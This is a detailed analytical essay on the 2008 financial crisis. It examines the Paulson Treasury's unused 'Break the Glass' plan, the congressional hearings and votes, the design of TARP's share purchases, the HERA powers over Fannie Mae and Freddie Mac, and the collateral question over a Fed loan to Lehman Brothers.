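Neither man described anything like TARP. Paulson's proposal would have taken effect once a firm was at or near bankruptcy, and it contained no plan to put capital into banks that were still open. Both men also presented the power as a reform for calmer times. Paulson introduced his proposal with the words "looking beyond the immediate market challenges of today".

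### How Congress answered

The House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on the subject on 10 July, with Paulson and Bernanke as the only witnesses. It had already held one in October 2007 on whether regulators could respond to threats to the financial system, and published the record as *Systemic Risk* (2008). This time Barney Frank, the chairman, opened by asking whether they could "get by until the end of the year" with the powers they had. Paulson said, and Bernanke agreed, that the most pressing need was a way to wind down large uninsured firms, but that it would take time.

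Several members were less patient. Paul Kanjorski, a Pennsylvania Democrat, pointed out that the next Congress could not act for about nine months, and asked whether the Fed or the Treasury needed emergency legislation in the meantime. Paulson replied that one seldom has all the tools one would like. John Campbell, a California Republican, asked if Congress could provide anything quickly. Paulson said there was an "urgent need" for more tools, but he did not think Congress would be "able to reasonably give us any tool right now". Bernanke said he would be happy to help if Congress wanted to act.

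Near the end, Jackie Speier, a California Democrat and one of the committee's newest members, warned that another Bear Stearns could happen within six months, while they were all campaigning for re-election. Frank told her it was "a disservice" to suggest that the Fed lacked authority. He thought starting on a bill and getting it "bogged down in the Senate or elsewhere" would create more uncertainty than waiting. He believed the government had enough power to respond to a crisis but not to prevent one, and he hoped to finish a law early in 2009.

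This exchange is some evidence against the officials' claim, because members of both parties offered, however vaguely, to pass emergency powers before a disaster, and the Treasury secretary turned them down. His reasons may have been good ones, since an urgent public request might have started the run on Lehman that he feared. He was just as reassuring about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, saying that the only tool he wanted for them was a reform of their regulator. Before the month ended, he asked for and received authority to support both companies with public money. Paulson's testimony is therefore a poor guide to the powers he thought he needed.

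These offers do not show that a majority would have supported a bank rescue. They came from a handful of people on a committee of 70, and none of them mentioned public capital. Kanjorski himself said that taxpayers "cannot be asked to bail out financial institutions". Spencer Bachus of Alabama, the committee's senior Republican, wanted an orderly way for firms to fail, with shareholders and creditors taking the losses. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked whether the country now had capitalism for the poor and socialism for the rich, since nobody would rescue a pizzeria in his district. Such members might have liked a bill to close investment banks at their creditors' expense, but they would have objected to a bill to buy shares in banks for the same reasons they were already objecting to the Bear Stearns loan.

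### Did anyone send Congress a bill?

Neither the Treasury nor the Fed seems to have drafted a proposal. "I haven't seen anybody draft anything," Frank said at the hearing, adding that neither institution had asked the committee for anything specific. Paulson and Bernanke were sitting in front of him and did not correct him. He complained that many people believed in urgency "in principle, but not on paper". The only text that came up was a proposal from the Financial Services Roundtable, an industry group, and Kanjorski described it as a plan to reorganize supervision.

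Frank had no draft either. When reporters asked him afterwards about the Treasury's role in closing failed firms, he said, "If I knew the answer to that, we would already have the bill," according to American Banker's *Frank Reborn as Fan of Fed Empowerment*.

Geithner's statement to the crisis commission that Paulson proposed legislation soon after Bear Stearns is hard to reconcile with this, unless "proposed" means that he called for it in speeches. Paulson's account from late 2008 supports that reading. In *Remarks by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. at The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library*, he recalled that he and Bernanke "spoke of the need for this authority in the future" but accepted that they would rely on existing tools for the time being. He did not mention any draft legislation or any refusal.

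Frank was probably right that a permanent system could not be ready by the autumn, since even after the crash Congress took until 2010 to pass one. A short, temporary law of the kind Kanjorski raised would have been a smaller task, but nobody wrote one before Lehman failed, 67 days after the hearing.

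## What had the Treasury prepared before Lehman failed, and why did it not ask Congress for it?

Two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, had written a secret plan for a bank rescue nearly three months before Frank complained in July that nobody had drafted anything. The "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan proposed a $500 billion fund and listed most of the measures the government took in October. But it was a ten-page memo rather than a bill, and Kashkari later described it as "no details just concepts".

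### How the plan came about

Paulson put Kashkari, a former Goldman Sachs banker, in charge of housing policy in the summer of 2007. In Marketplace's *The man in charge of TARP* (2018), Kashkari recalls protesting that he knew nothing about housing, and Paulson replying that nobody else at the Treasury did either. In January 2008 they called Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor at the Fed, who said this might be a one-in-100-year event. Kashkari says the call made them think they should prepare for the worst.

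According to Jester and colleagues, Paulson asked his staff in February to explore options with the Fed. Swagel says the work began with the collapse of Bear Stearns in March, and that the Treasury had not considered spending public money on financial firms before then. Perhaps little came of the February request until the collapse made it urgent. Kashkari and Swagel then wrote more than a dozen drafts of the memo, discussing it with colleagues at the Treasury, the Fed's headquarters and the New York Fed. On 15 April Paulson took them to Bernanke's office to present it.

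### The four options

The memo's premise was that banks had too little capital. Kashkari and Swagel offered four ways to raise it:

1. The Treasury could buy mortgage assets from banks.
2. It could insure those assets against losses and leave them with the banks.
3. The Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, could refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Fewer borrowers would then default, and the banks' assets would recover some of their value.
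4. The Treasury could buy shares in the banks.

Outside economists had estimated that American financial institutions would lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities. Kashkari and Swagel proposed a fund twice that size, and expected a mixture of asset purchases, share purchases and private money to roughly offset the losses.

Paulson liked the first option best. Private managers would look after the assets, and taxpayers would take any losses and keep any gains. He thought that banks rid of their bad mortgages would lend more freely. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin obtained the memo for his book *Too Big to Fail*, and his *Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013) quotes two of the drawbacks it listed. There was "no guarantee banks will resume lending", and buying assets would not by itself provide help for homeowners, "for which there would be enormous political pressure".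 Both became common complaints about TARP, so the two men understood the politics of a bailout fairly well in April.

Bernanke and Paulson thought the plan reasonable. But Kashkari told Marketplace they said there was "no way" to take it to Congress, which would call them crazy. They decided to shelve it and hope they would not need it.

### What $500 billion would have bought

The options differ greatly in how much capital they create. Suppose banks own $1 trillion of mortgage securities, about what Swagel says they held that autumn, and record them at the current market price. Suppose also that the Treasury has $500 billion to spend.

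| What the Treasury buys | Value in the banks' books | Change in bank capital |
|---|---|---|
| Securities at market price | $500 billion | None |
| Securities at 25% above market price | $400 billion | +$100 billion |
| Securities at market price, after news of the fund lifts all prices by 10% | $500 billion | +$100 billion |
| Loans that the banks still record at 25% above market price | $625 billion | −$125 billion |
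| New bank shares | None | +$500 billion |

As with the insolvent bank described earlier, buying assets does not by itself add capital unless the Treasury overpays. Spending *S* at a premium of *m* over the assets' value adds *S* × *m*/(1 + *m*). At a 25% premium, the Treasury would have to spend $2.5 trillion on assets to add as much capital as it could by buying $500 billion of shares.

Swagel denies that the Treasury needed to overpay. In September 2008 he argued on the economist Gregory Mankiw's blog that merely announcing a large fund would raise prices, as in the third row, so banks would gain on every security they owned, including those they kept. Paulson hoped for the same effect. The effect depends on investors believing that the fund will improve the market, and banks lose the gain if prices fall back.

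The fourth row is the dangerous case, because a bank that sells an overvalued loan at its market price must admit the loss. René Stulz, an economist whose comment appears with Swagel's paper, points out that banks recognize losses on individual loans slowly, as borrowers stop paying, but have to mark securities down at once. In October, Jester and colleagues had a related worry that successful auctions might set prices so low that banks would look weaker than their creditors had thought.

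Buying shares avoids the pricing problem but is less efficient when a bank is already insolvent. *Lowering the Cost of Bank Recapitalization* (2009) points out that the first public money goes to covering creditors' losses. It also warns that the government might have to buy so many shares that it would effectively nationalize the banks.

If the Treasury charges a bank too little for insuring its assets, it subsidizes the bank, much as it would by overpaying for them. Swagel thinks insurance is politically easier because the public sees no spending until there are losses.

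### Why the plan stayed on the shelf

In April the economy was still growing, and the tax rebates Congress had approved in February were only beginning to go out. Swagel calls it "unimaginable" that Congress would then have given the Treasury secretary a $500 billion fund, and "doubly unimaginable" that it would have done so if the Treasury was not going to use the money at once. Jester and colleagues give the same reason for not asking, and also mention the danger of a refusal.

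This was a forecast, and neither Kashkari nor Swagel mentions testing it by showing the plan to anyone in Congress. The first half is easy to believe, but the second looks weaker because three months later Paulson asked Congress for money to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, hoping he would never have to spend it.

The officials also thought the danger might be passing. When the Fed began lending to investment banks in March, Treasury staff believed it had removed the risk of another sudden collapse like that of Bear Stearns. The fall in house prices seemed to be slowing that spring, and the Treasury expected growth to recover in 2009. In February its economists had predicted unemployment of 5.5 to 6% by the end of the year, or 6.5% or more if the financial trouble became worse than expected. It reached 7.2%. With these expectations, officials had little reason to risk a political fight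 over a bank rescue, whatever they thought Congress would do.

Paulson first tried to persuade the banks to rely on private money, and by April 2008 he had seen how little persuasion alone could achieve. Citigroup raised $7.5 billion from Abu Dhabi in November 2007 and almost $10 billion more from the governments of Singapore and Kuwait in January. Paulson urged other large banks to raise money too, but most of their chief executives resisted because they did not want to dilute their shareholders and feared that raising capital would make them look weak. The Treasury also tried to persuade Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan to set up a fund of at least $75 billion to buy assets from the investment vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets. The banks could not agree on prices, and the fund never opened.

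He also disliked the strongest option in the memo. According to Jester and colleagues, he opposed almost anything that could be called nationalization. He thought it would invite political interference, and that banks in government hands would struggle to become profitable and private again. Jester, Nason and Norton shared his distaste, describing putting public capital into banks as "anathema to our deeply held policy views".

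This makes it hard to tell how much of the reluctance was about Congress. Swagel says that Paulson sincerely preferred buying assets, and also that a proposal to buy shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. Both may be true, but if Paulson did not want to buy shares and expected Congress to refuse, he had little reason to find out whether it would. Luigi Zingales, another economist commenting on Swagel's paper, argues more generally that any decision looks like the best one available if its defender gets to choose the constraints. He adds that these constraints seemed to change within weeks, when the Treasury changed its mind.

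Swagel lists the Treasury's disorganization among its "self-imposed hurdles", separately from the legal and political limits it faced. He adds that relations between Treasury and White House staff were sometimes strained. Zingales thinks the department was also short of senior people, as departments often are near the end of an administration.

Of these reasons, only the need for a new law strictly prevented the Treasury from acting. The forecast that Congress would refuse was a judgment, though probably a sound one for a $500 billion request in April. Paulson's dislike of public ownership and the Treasury's hopes for the economy had nothing to do with Congress, and the Treasury could have turned its ten pages of concepts into a draft bill without congressional approval.

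### From buying assets to buying shares

On 17 September, two days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Paulson told his staff that whatever they did next had to be simple, overwhelming and explicitly approved by Congress. He ruled out loopholes, such as reinterpreting July's housing law to use $300 billion meant for homeowners. That evening they went back to the options from the spring. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill for a $700 billion fund to buy "mortgage-related assets". Kashkari says the sum reflected how much Paulson thought Congress could be persuaded to grant.

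Paulson began to change his mind before the bill became law. After the House rejected the first version, Bernanke and Jester's team told him that ending the crisis would most likely require putting capital into banks. Paulson agreed and told President Bush so. The final law allowed the Treasury to buy mortgage assets and, after consulting the Fed chairman, "any other financial instrument" it considered necessary for financial stability. On the day it passed, Paulson told his staff to find a way to put equity into the banks.

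Swagel insists that this was not a bait and switch, because the Treasury planned to buy assets and changed course as markets worsened. Jester and colleagues say they wanted a broad law because they had doubts about relying on asset purchases. In either case, the Treasury got the power to buy bank shares without openly asking for it. This fits Swagel's view that an open request would have failed. It also suggests that, in the spring, officials would not have needed to ask Congress explicitly to endorse public ownership of banks.

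Speed was the deciding factor. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and the Treasury would have had to design auctions that could price them. The first auction, in early December, would have bought perhaps a few hundred million dollars' worth. Later auctions might have reached $5 billion to $10 billion a month, so spending the money could have taken two years or more. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008), written just after the law passed, proposed buying both assets and shares, and suggested that the Treasury might have to limit share purchases to larger national banks. The Treasury instead opened its share-purchase programme to healthy banks of every size, starting with nine of the largest.

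The Capital Purchase Program, as the Treasury called it, had $250 billion to spend, on these terms:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The Treasury bought preferred shares, which generally carried no vote and ranked ahead of ordinary shares for payment | To keep the government out of running banks and make repayment likelier |
| Each bank could sell shares worth 1 to 3% of its risk-weighted assets (a total that counts safer assets for less), up to $25 billion | To spread the $250 billion across the system |
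| Banks paid a 5% dividend for five years and 9% after that | To make the money attractive at first and expensive to keep |
| The Treasury received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price | To give taxpayers part of any recovery |
| Banks could keep paying dividends to their other shareholders, but not raise them | To persuade healthy banks to join |
| Banks had to restrict severance pay and bonuses that encouraged excessive risk | To meet the conditions that Congress had set |

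Most of these terms address Paulson's own objections to nationalization. The Treasury could have written them in April, and a bill that included them might have alarmed Republicans less than a bare request to buy banks.

The Treasury had no legal power to make a bank accept government capital. Judicial Watch, a campaign group, sued for the talking points that Paulson used with the chief executives of nine banks on 13 October, and says they show that the banks had no choice. But Swagel says that most of the nine needed little persuading. Paulson's pressure worked better than it had in 2007, when he had no money to offer.

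The government committed $250 billion to banks through this and related programmes and got back $275 billion. But the $250 billion did not cover the banks' whole capital shortfall. The New York Fed estimated that autumn that banks might need as much as $100 billion more in a moderate recession and $250 billion or more in a severe one. The $500 billion fund from the spring would therefore have been about the right size if the Treasury had spent all of it on shares.

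### How much time the earlier work saved

The memo let officials settle on their options within a day or two of Lehman's failure, but it saved them little of the work that followed. Swagel says the terms of the share purchases went from "not far past the starting line" to completion in the four days from 9 to 13 October. Staff had previously worked on a scheme to match private investment, but it became useless once private investors disappeared. When members of Congress asked Kashkari how many people he would need to run TARP, he guessed a dozen, but six months later the Treasury had hired 140.

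At the conference where Swagel presented his paper, the economist David Romer asked why the September bill was so minimal if the Treasury had been planning since March. Zingales asked what people would say about a hurricane plan that took two months to start working. Swagel describes the three-page bill as a starting point for negotiation but concedes that its brevity was a mistake. In his defense, some of the delay was unforeseeable, because Congress attached conditions to asset purchases that complicated the auctions.

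Officials at the Treasury and the Fed circulated the memo through a dozen drafts, and its full text stayed secret until Sorkin obtained it. They could have drafted a bill and terms for buying shares in the same way, despite the risk that a leaked bill might frighten the markets, which is the best excuse for not doing more.

Twenty-six days passed between Paulson's request to congressional leaders and the announcement that the Treasury would put capital into banks. Congress took the first 15 days, and the Treasury and its partners spent the other 11 designing the programme. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 18% in the first week of the design work.

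## Why did Congress grant powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in July 2008?

On 30 July 2008, nearly seven weeks before Lehman failed, President Bush signed a law that let the Treasury put unlimited public money into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Paulson had asked for the power only 17 days earlier, and both companies were still operating. Any defense of the officials' claim has to account for this case, because Congress gave a Treasury secretary more or less what he wanted before the disaster he feared.

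### Private companies with an unwritten guarantee

Congress had chartered both companies to make home loans easier to get. They bought mortgages from lenders, bundled them into securities, guaranteed those securities against default and sold them to investors. They also borrowed heavily to keep a large stock of mortgage securities themselves. Together they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, almost half of the country's home loans, according to *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* (Jester, Kabaker and colleagues, 2018), an account by Treasury officials who worked on the rescue under Bush and Obama. Foreign investors, including the governments of China, Japan and Russia, held about $800 billion of the companies' debt.

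The government had never promised to repay that debt. Investors assumed it would because of the companies' charters, their tax exemptions, and the $2.25 billion credit line each had at the Treasury. The companies could therefore borrow almost as cheaply as the government. The law also let them operate with very little capital, equal to 2.5% of the mortgages they held and 0.45% of those they only guaranteed.

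How much capital they really had depended on the method of counting. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, set out several measures in a letter that July:

| Measure of the two companies' combined capital | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regulator's definition, end of March 2008 | More than $80 billion |
| Ordinary accounting rules, end of March 2008 | $55 billion |
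| Assets minus debts at estimated market values, end of March 2008 | $7 billion |
| Stock market value of their shares, 11 July 2008 | $11 billion |

The regulator used the first measure and called both companies adequately capitalized. By the third measure, a further loss of 0.14% on the mortgages they owned or guaranteed would have left them insolvent.

### Why earlier reforms had failed

Some members of Congress had worried about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for years. Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, had introduced a bill to tighten regulation six years earlier but found no cosponsor in either party. A later bill passed the Senate Banking Committee but never reached the Senate floor. One of its supporters recalled in the Congressional Record (2008) that Fannie Mae's opposition made such legislation "dead on arrival". In May 2007 the House passed a reform bill, which also failed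 to become law. Paulson said people had warned him when he came to Washington that the subject was a "holy war".

The companies' regulator made the problem slightly worse in March 2008. The government wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy more mortgages because most other buyers had disappeared, so the regulator reduced the capital it required of them from 30% above the legal minimum to 20%. In return, the companies promised to raise new money from investors. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Wiggins, Henken and colleagues, 2021) reports that Fannie Mae raised $7.4 billion and Freddie Mac raised nothing.

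By July 2008, earlier failed attempts at reform had left Congress with a bill for a stronger regulator that both chambers had debated at length, whereas nobody had drafted anything comparable for investment banks.

### From the request to the Senate hearing

On 7 July analysts at Lehman Brothers published a report suggesting that the two companies might need $75 billion of new capital. Their shares had already lost more than 70% of their value in a year, and PBS News Hour reported that they lost half of what was left in a week. But lenders were still willing to fund the companies. On 14 July Freddie Mac sold $3 billion of debt to eager buyers, according to PBS News Hour's *U.S. Government Takes Steps to Back Struggling Mortgage Giants* (2008). Members of Congress could therefore see a collapse in share prices, but they had to infer the wider danger.

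Paulson spent the weekend of 12 and 13 July consulting congressional leaders, the Fed, the regulator and the companies. On Sunday evening he publicly asked Congress for a larger credit line for the companies, the power to buy their shares, and a role for the Fed in advising their new regulator, but he named no sum. The Fed agreed to lend to both companies while Congress considered the request, though neither ever borrowed. It used a clause that requires government-backed securities as collateral but does not require an emergency.

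Two days later, Paulson defended the plan at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Recent Developments in U.S. Financial Markets and Regulatory Responses to Them* (2008). Several senators disliked that the plan didn't specify an amount. Jim Bunning, a Kentucky Republican, had told Bernanke earlier that day that Paulson was "asking for a blank check", according to AP's *Paulson sees mortgage assistance as backup* (2008). Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, said the cost might reach $1 trillion.

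Paulson replied that if you have a squirt gun in your pocket, you may have to take it out, but "if you have got a bazooka and people know you have got it", you probably will not need to. The reasoning is sound, though limited. If government support has no limit, lenders gain nothing by leaving early. But if they fear losses of $75 billion and know the government will cover only $50 billion, each has a reason to leave before the money runs out, and their departure causes the failure that the fund was meant to prevent.

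The argument works for a company that is solvent but has lost the market's trust. If the company is already insolvent, the Treasury will have to pay. Paulson told the senators that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were viable and that there was no plan to put equity into them. Bunning was unconvinced because, in his experience, money of this kind "always gets used" when Congress provides it.

Tester asked several times what would happen if Congress did nothing. Paulson said that the companies were essential to the housing market and that investors all over the world owned their securities, but he would not speculate further. He also said that no sudden deterioration had prompted the request. By Paulson's account, Frank had told him that Congress would need screaming, and these answers were almost the opposite. Congress still gave him what he asked for.

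### The danger of saying no

The Congressional Budget Office sent its estimate to the House on 22 July. It thought there was probably a better than even chance that the Treasury would never use the power. It expected the proposal to cost $25 billion, averaged over all the possibilities, including no cost at all. Because that average included the cases with no cost, a chance of use below 50% implied an average cost above $50 billion if the power was used. The Congressional Research Service's *Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008* drew this conclusion later in the year. In its July letter, the budget office also put the chance of additional losses above $100 billion at almost 5%.

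It also warned that investors already seemed to assume Congress would grant the power, so a refusal could set off turmoil in the financial and housing markets. Paulson had worried about this "catch-22" before he asked. But members of Congress could see the same danger, which gave them a strong reason to agree. In defending their silence that spring, the officials do not seem to consider that the harm from a refusal might also make a refusal less likely.

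### The votes

Congress added the Treasury's request to a housing bill that was nearly finished, so Paulson did not need a new one. The Congressional Research Service traces the law back to an energy bill that the House passed in August 2007. The Senate turned it into a housing bill in April 2008, the House added the new regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in May, and the Senate passed another version on 11 July, two days before Paulson's announcement.

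The bill also included measures that Democrats had wanted for months. It let the Federal Housing Administration insure up to $300 billion of refinanced mortgages if lenders wrote down what borrowers owed. It gave state and local governments about $4 billion to buy and repair foreclosed homes, and it gave first-time buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500. The refinancing programme resembled one of the four options in the Treasury's secret April memo.

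The House voted on 23 July and the Senate on Saturday 26 July. The party totals below come from ProPublica's *House Vote 301*, *House Vote 519* and *Senate Vote 186*. Each lists votes for the measure first. The May vote was on an earlier amendment to the same bill.

| Vote | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | 227–0 | 39–154 | 266–154 |
| House, 23 July | 227–3 | 45–149 | 272–152 |
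| Senate, 26 July | 43–0 | 27–13 | 72–13, including two independents |

President Bush had resisted parts of the bill but gave way before the House vote. Barack Obama and John McCain, who were running to succeed him, both supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush yields on housing bill, which now goes to Senate*. The newspaper's *Congress tosses a life preserver to housing market* attributed the bill's large majority in the Senate to election-year anxiety about the economy.

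The two House votes were similar, even though between the two the companies' shares had collapsed and Paulson had added an unlimited claim on the Treasury. The bill gained a net six Republican votes. Democrats again supplied 227 votes, enough to pass it without any Republicans. This counts against Swagel's view that Democrats needed Republican cover to support a bank rescue, because in July they voted to rescue two very large financial companies while three-quarters of the Republicans who voted were opposed. But the bill also included help for homeowners, and nobody can tell from these totals how Democrats would have voted on the Treasury's request alone.

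### What the law allowed

Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury secretary could buy the companies' shares and debt "in such amounts as the Secretary may determine", on whatever terms he chose. He first had to find that the purchase was necessary to stabilize financial markets, keep mortgage finance available and protect the taxpayer. The only real limit on the amount was the ceiling on federal borrowing, which Congress had raised by $800 billion. The power expired on 31 December 2009. The Treasury had chosen that date because it thought Congress would not accept a request unlimited in both money and time, and because it wanted to leave the next administration some room.

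The law also created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), a regulator with broader power to set capital requirements. The FHFA could put either company into conservatorship, in which the government runs a troubled firm, or into receivership, as the FDIC does with failed banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* explains that before HERA the government had no clear legal authority to deal with the insolvency of either company. Congress had now supplied the three parts of a decisive rescue, but only for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: public capital, resolution authority, and enough money to make the unwritten guarantee believable.

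Under one clause, which caused trouble later, the companies did not have to sell the Treasury anything "without mutual agreement". Jester and colleagues say the companies still had enough influence in Congress to get this requirement added. But Paulson had offered the same condition himself at the hearing on 15 July. He said any investment would be on terms agreed with the company, and that he had told both companies he would not force one on them. The condition may have been needed to get their support.

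### The takeover

The new law gave the Fed access to the companies' internal records for the first time. In August a team of bank examiners, led by the Fed, reviewed the companies' mortgages and estimated how much more the companies might lose. The examiners considered a sharp nationwide fall in house prices, which the companies' managers had not done, and found potential losses of $60 billion to $70 billion, enough to suggest that both companies were already insolvent. Some of the companies' official capital also consisted of future tax deductions, which bank regulators count only to a limited extent. The managers kept insisting that they had enough capital, though Jester and colleagues recall that the worst case at one meeting repeatedly became the best case at the next.

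The Treasury did not want to invest in companies in this condition while their shareholders stayed in charge, and it doubted that their boards would accept terms harsh enough to protect taxpayers. A conservator could accept those terms on the companies' behalf, but only the FHFA could appoint one, and it needed legal grounds. On 25 August the Treasury learned that the FHFA's own examiners had just written to both companies saying that each had more capital than the rules required.

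FHFA staff suggested citing unsafe business practices as the grounds for a takeover instead. The Treasury, the Fed and another bank regulator thought these violations too minor to justify one. They returned to the August estimates, which covered possible losses in a deeper downturn as well as the companies' present accounts. The FHFA's staff accepted this analysis and reversed their finding. On 7 September the government announced that it had taken control of both companies.

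The Treasury promised to cover the gap whenever either company's debts exceeded its assets, up to $100 billion each. Because it signed the agreements before its power expired, it could keep paying after 2009. It also replaced both chief executives, whom Paulson had praised in July, and took the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares. The Obama administration raised the limits in 2009, and the government eventually invested about $191 billion. By 2018 the companies had paid the government more than $285 billion in dividends.

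### How far the episode counts against the officials' claim

HERA is an imperfect counterexample to Bernanke's "never", because members had more evidence than a warning. The companies' shares had collapsed, Bear Stearns had nearly failed in March, and the FDIC had just taken over IndyMac, a large mortgage lender. But Bernanke's condition was an actual failure and the damage that followed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not failed, and most of the damage was still a forecast. If his statement covers rescue powers in general, it is too strong. Swagel's condition, that the crisis had to be "at the doorstep", fits July quite well.

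The best argument for treating the case as special is the companies' relationship with the government. Congress had created them, American and foreign investors already believed that taxpayers stood behind them, and their failure would have hurt anyone trying to buy a house or refinance a mortgage. Members could reasonably think they were acknowledging an existing obligation rather than creating a new one. No bank had quite this standing, and investment banks had much less of it. The companies also had supporters in both parties, and conservatives who hated the rescue had wanted a stronger regulator for years.

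The housing bill already moving through Congress only partly explains why Congress granted these powers in July, because a suitable bill was also available in the spring. The Senate had passed an earlier version on 10 April, five days before Bernanke saw the Treasury's plan for a bank rescue, and the House passed its own version on 8 May. The Treasury could have tried to attach money for banks, though this would have been much harder than attaching money for mortgage companies and might have caused the bill to fail.

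Paulson's assurances matter more. His main selling point in July was that he hoped never to use the money, and Congress's budget analysts thought he probably wouldn't. Swagel thought the same hope would have doomed a request in April. A similar argument might have helped the case for a bank fund that spring if Paulson had been willing to make it, but it would have been harder to make honestly, because the Treasury's plan assumed that banks needed the capital.

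I would therefore not go from this vote to the conclusion that Congress would have passed TARP in July.

### Did using the power make the September request harder?

Paulson announced the takeover 54 days after he told the Senate that he had no plan to invest in the companies. Less than two weeks later he asked Congress for $700 billion. On 23 September, when senators brought up the July powers, which he had compared to a bazooka, he told them they could be "darn glad" they had given them to him, according to the transcript in CNN's *Bailout, Banking Hearing* (2008).

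Opponents used the bazooka phrase against Paulson. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, said in *Amidst Senate Hearings and Stock Slumps, Taxpayer Group Vows New Fight* that he had fired his bazooka at taxpayers' wallets. In a speech in the Congressional Record, even a senator who supported the September bill distanced it from the takeover, calling the help for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a bailout and the new bill "something different".

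Paulson probably did lose some trust in Congress over the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In July he had no finding that the companies were insolvent, but Jester and colleagues say that people at the Treasury already feared they were in serious jeopardy, and he did not tell senators this. Members who had accepted his assurances had less reason to accept new ones. It is unclear how many votes this changed. Most House Republicans had opposed the July bill, HERA, before he used any of its powers, so their opposition did not begin with the takeover. Without HERA, the Treasury would have gone to Congress in September needing a rescue for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as well as for the banks.

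## Could the Federal Reserve have lawfully rescued Lehman Brothers without Congress?

HERA covered only Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When Lehman Brothers ran out of cash, a week after the government took over those two companies, the only public money that could reach it in time was a loan from the Fed. Bernanke says the law did not allow one. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, by the economist Laurence Ball (2016), examines the documents and concludes that it did. If Ball is right, officials could have put off Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September without asking Congress, and Congress's reluctance explains less than they say.

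### Why the argument is about collateral

Lehman clearly met two of the three main conditions in section 13(3), the emergency clause the Fed had used for Bear Stearns. Circumstances were unusual and exigent, and no private lender would lend Lehman the cash it needed. The dispute is over whether it met the third condition, that a loan be "secured to the satisfaction" of the New York Fed. Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve Board's chief lawyer, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this meant being "pretty confident you will be repaid".

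The clause did not require the borrower to be solvent. An insolvent firm can still have enough collateral, because some of its creditors cannot demand their money yet. Suppose a firm has assets worth $90 and owes $100, but $30 of the debt is not due for more than a year. Its creditors can demand at most $70 this year, and it has $90 to pledge. The Fed could lend the $70 and take first claim on everything the firm owns. The holders of the long-term debt would bear the loss.

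### The officials' case

Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's chief lawyer, told the FCIC in September 2010 that officials had come very close to saving Lehman. Bank of America and Barclays were both interested in buying it the weekend before it failed, but Bank of America dropped out on Saturday and bought Merrill Lynch instead. A group of Wall Street firms agreed to finance at least $30 billion of assets, mostly real estate, that Barclays did not want. On Sunday the officials learned that Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trades while the merger was pending, and the British regulators refused to waive the vote.

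Baxter gave two reasons why the Fed did not provide the guarantee itself. The first was that it would have been "naked", meaning unlimited and backed by no collateral, which section 13(3) did not allow. Ball agrees on this point. The second was that a buyer who has guaranteed a firm's debts has a strong reason to complete the purchase. If taxpayers gave the guarantee, Barclays could wait to see whether Lehman got worse and then walk away, and Lehman's shareholders might vote to stay independent at public expense.

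Bernanke told a House committee in April 2010 that, without a buyer, Lehman needed both substantial capital and an open-ended guarantee to open on Monday, and that no agency could supply either. Officials believed a loan alone would not have been enough, because creditors would have used it to get their money out. In his memoir, Bernanke recalls asking Geithner that Sunday about lending against the broadest possible collateral. Geithner replied that they would be "lending into an unstoppable run". The Fed would pay off the quickest creditors and be left with Lehman's bad assets, and the firm would fail anyway.

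Some outside economists agree with the officials. Cline and Gagnon (2013), in *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives*, judged that Lehman was probably deeply insolvent and that what little collateral it had was of doubtful quality and scattered among many affiliates. They put its net worth between −$100 billion and −$200 billion, a range they call "our guess" in the passage that FA Magazine's *Let's Put the Lehman Bailout Debate to Rest* quotes.

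Lehman used an accounting trick called Repo 105 to take about $50 billion of debts off its books just before each quarterly report. FA Magazine cites this as proof that Lehman was insolvent, but the trick removed assets along with the debts. It hid how much Lehman had borrowed and is weak evidence about whether its assets were worth enough to cover its debts. Bernanke testified that knowing about Repo 105 would not have materially changed the Fed's view of the firm.

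### What Lehman needed and what it could pledge

Ball estimates that Lehman needed to borrow about $88 billion to stay open for the four weeks from 15 September. It could have used the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, through which the Fed had been lending overnight to investment banks' trading firms since March. On 14 September the Fed expanded the collateral it would accept there to include listed shares, risky bonds and whole loans. Ball counts at least $131 billion of assets on Lehman's balance sheet that were eligible under the new rules.

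| Cash needed over four weeks | Amount | Assets the facility accepted | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repos that lenders would not renew | $66 billion | Mortgages and mortgage securities | $55 billion |
| Collateral demanded on derivatives | $9 billion | Corporate bonds and loans | $42 billion |
| Other commitments | $8 billion | Listed shares | $26 billion |
| Commercial paper and bonds falling due | $6 billion | Money market instruments and municipal bonds | $8 billion |
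| Less cash on hand | −$1 billion | | |
| Total | $88 billion | Total | $131 billion |

A careful lender advances less than the collateral is worth, and traders call the difference a haircut. When the Fed lent to Lehman's New York trading firm after the bankruptcy, it applied a 16.7% haircut to everything except government-backed securities. On those terms, $131 billion of collateral would have supported a loan of $109 billion, $21 billion more than Lehman needed.

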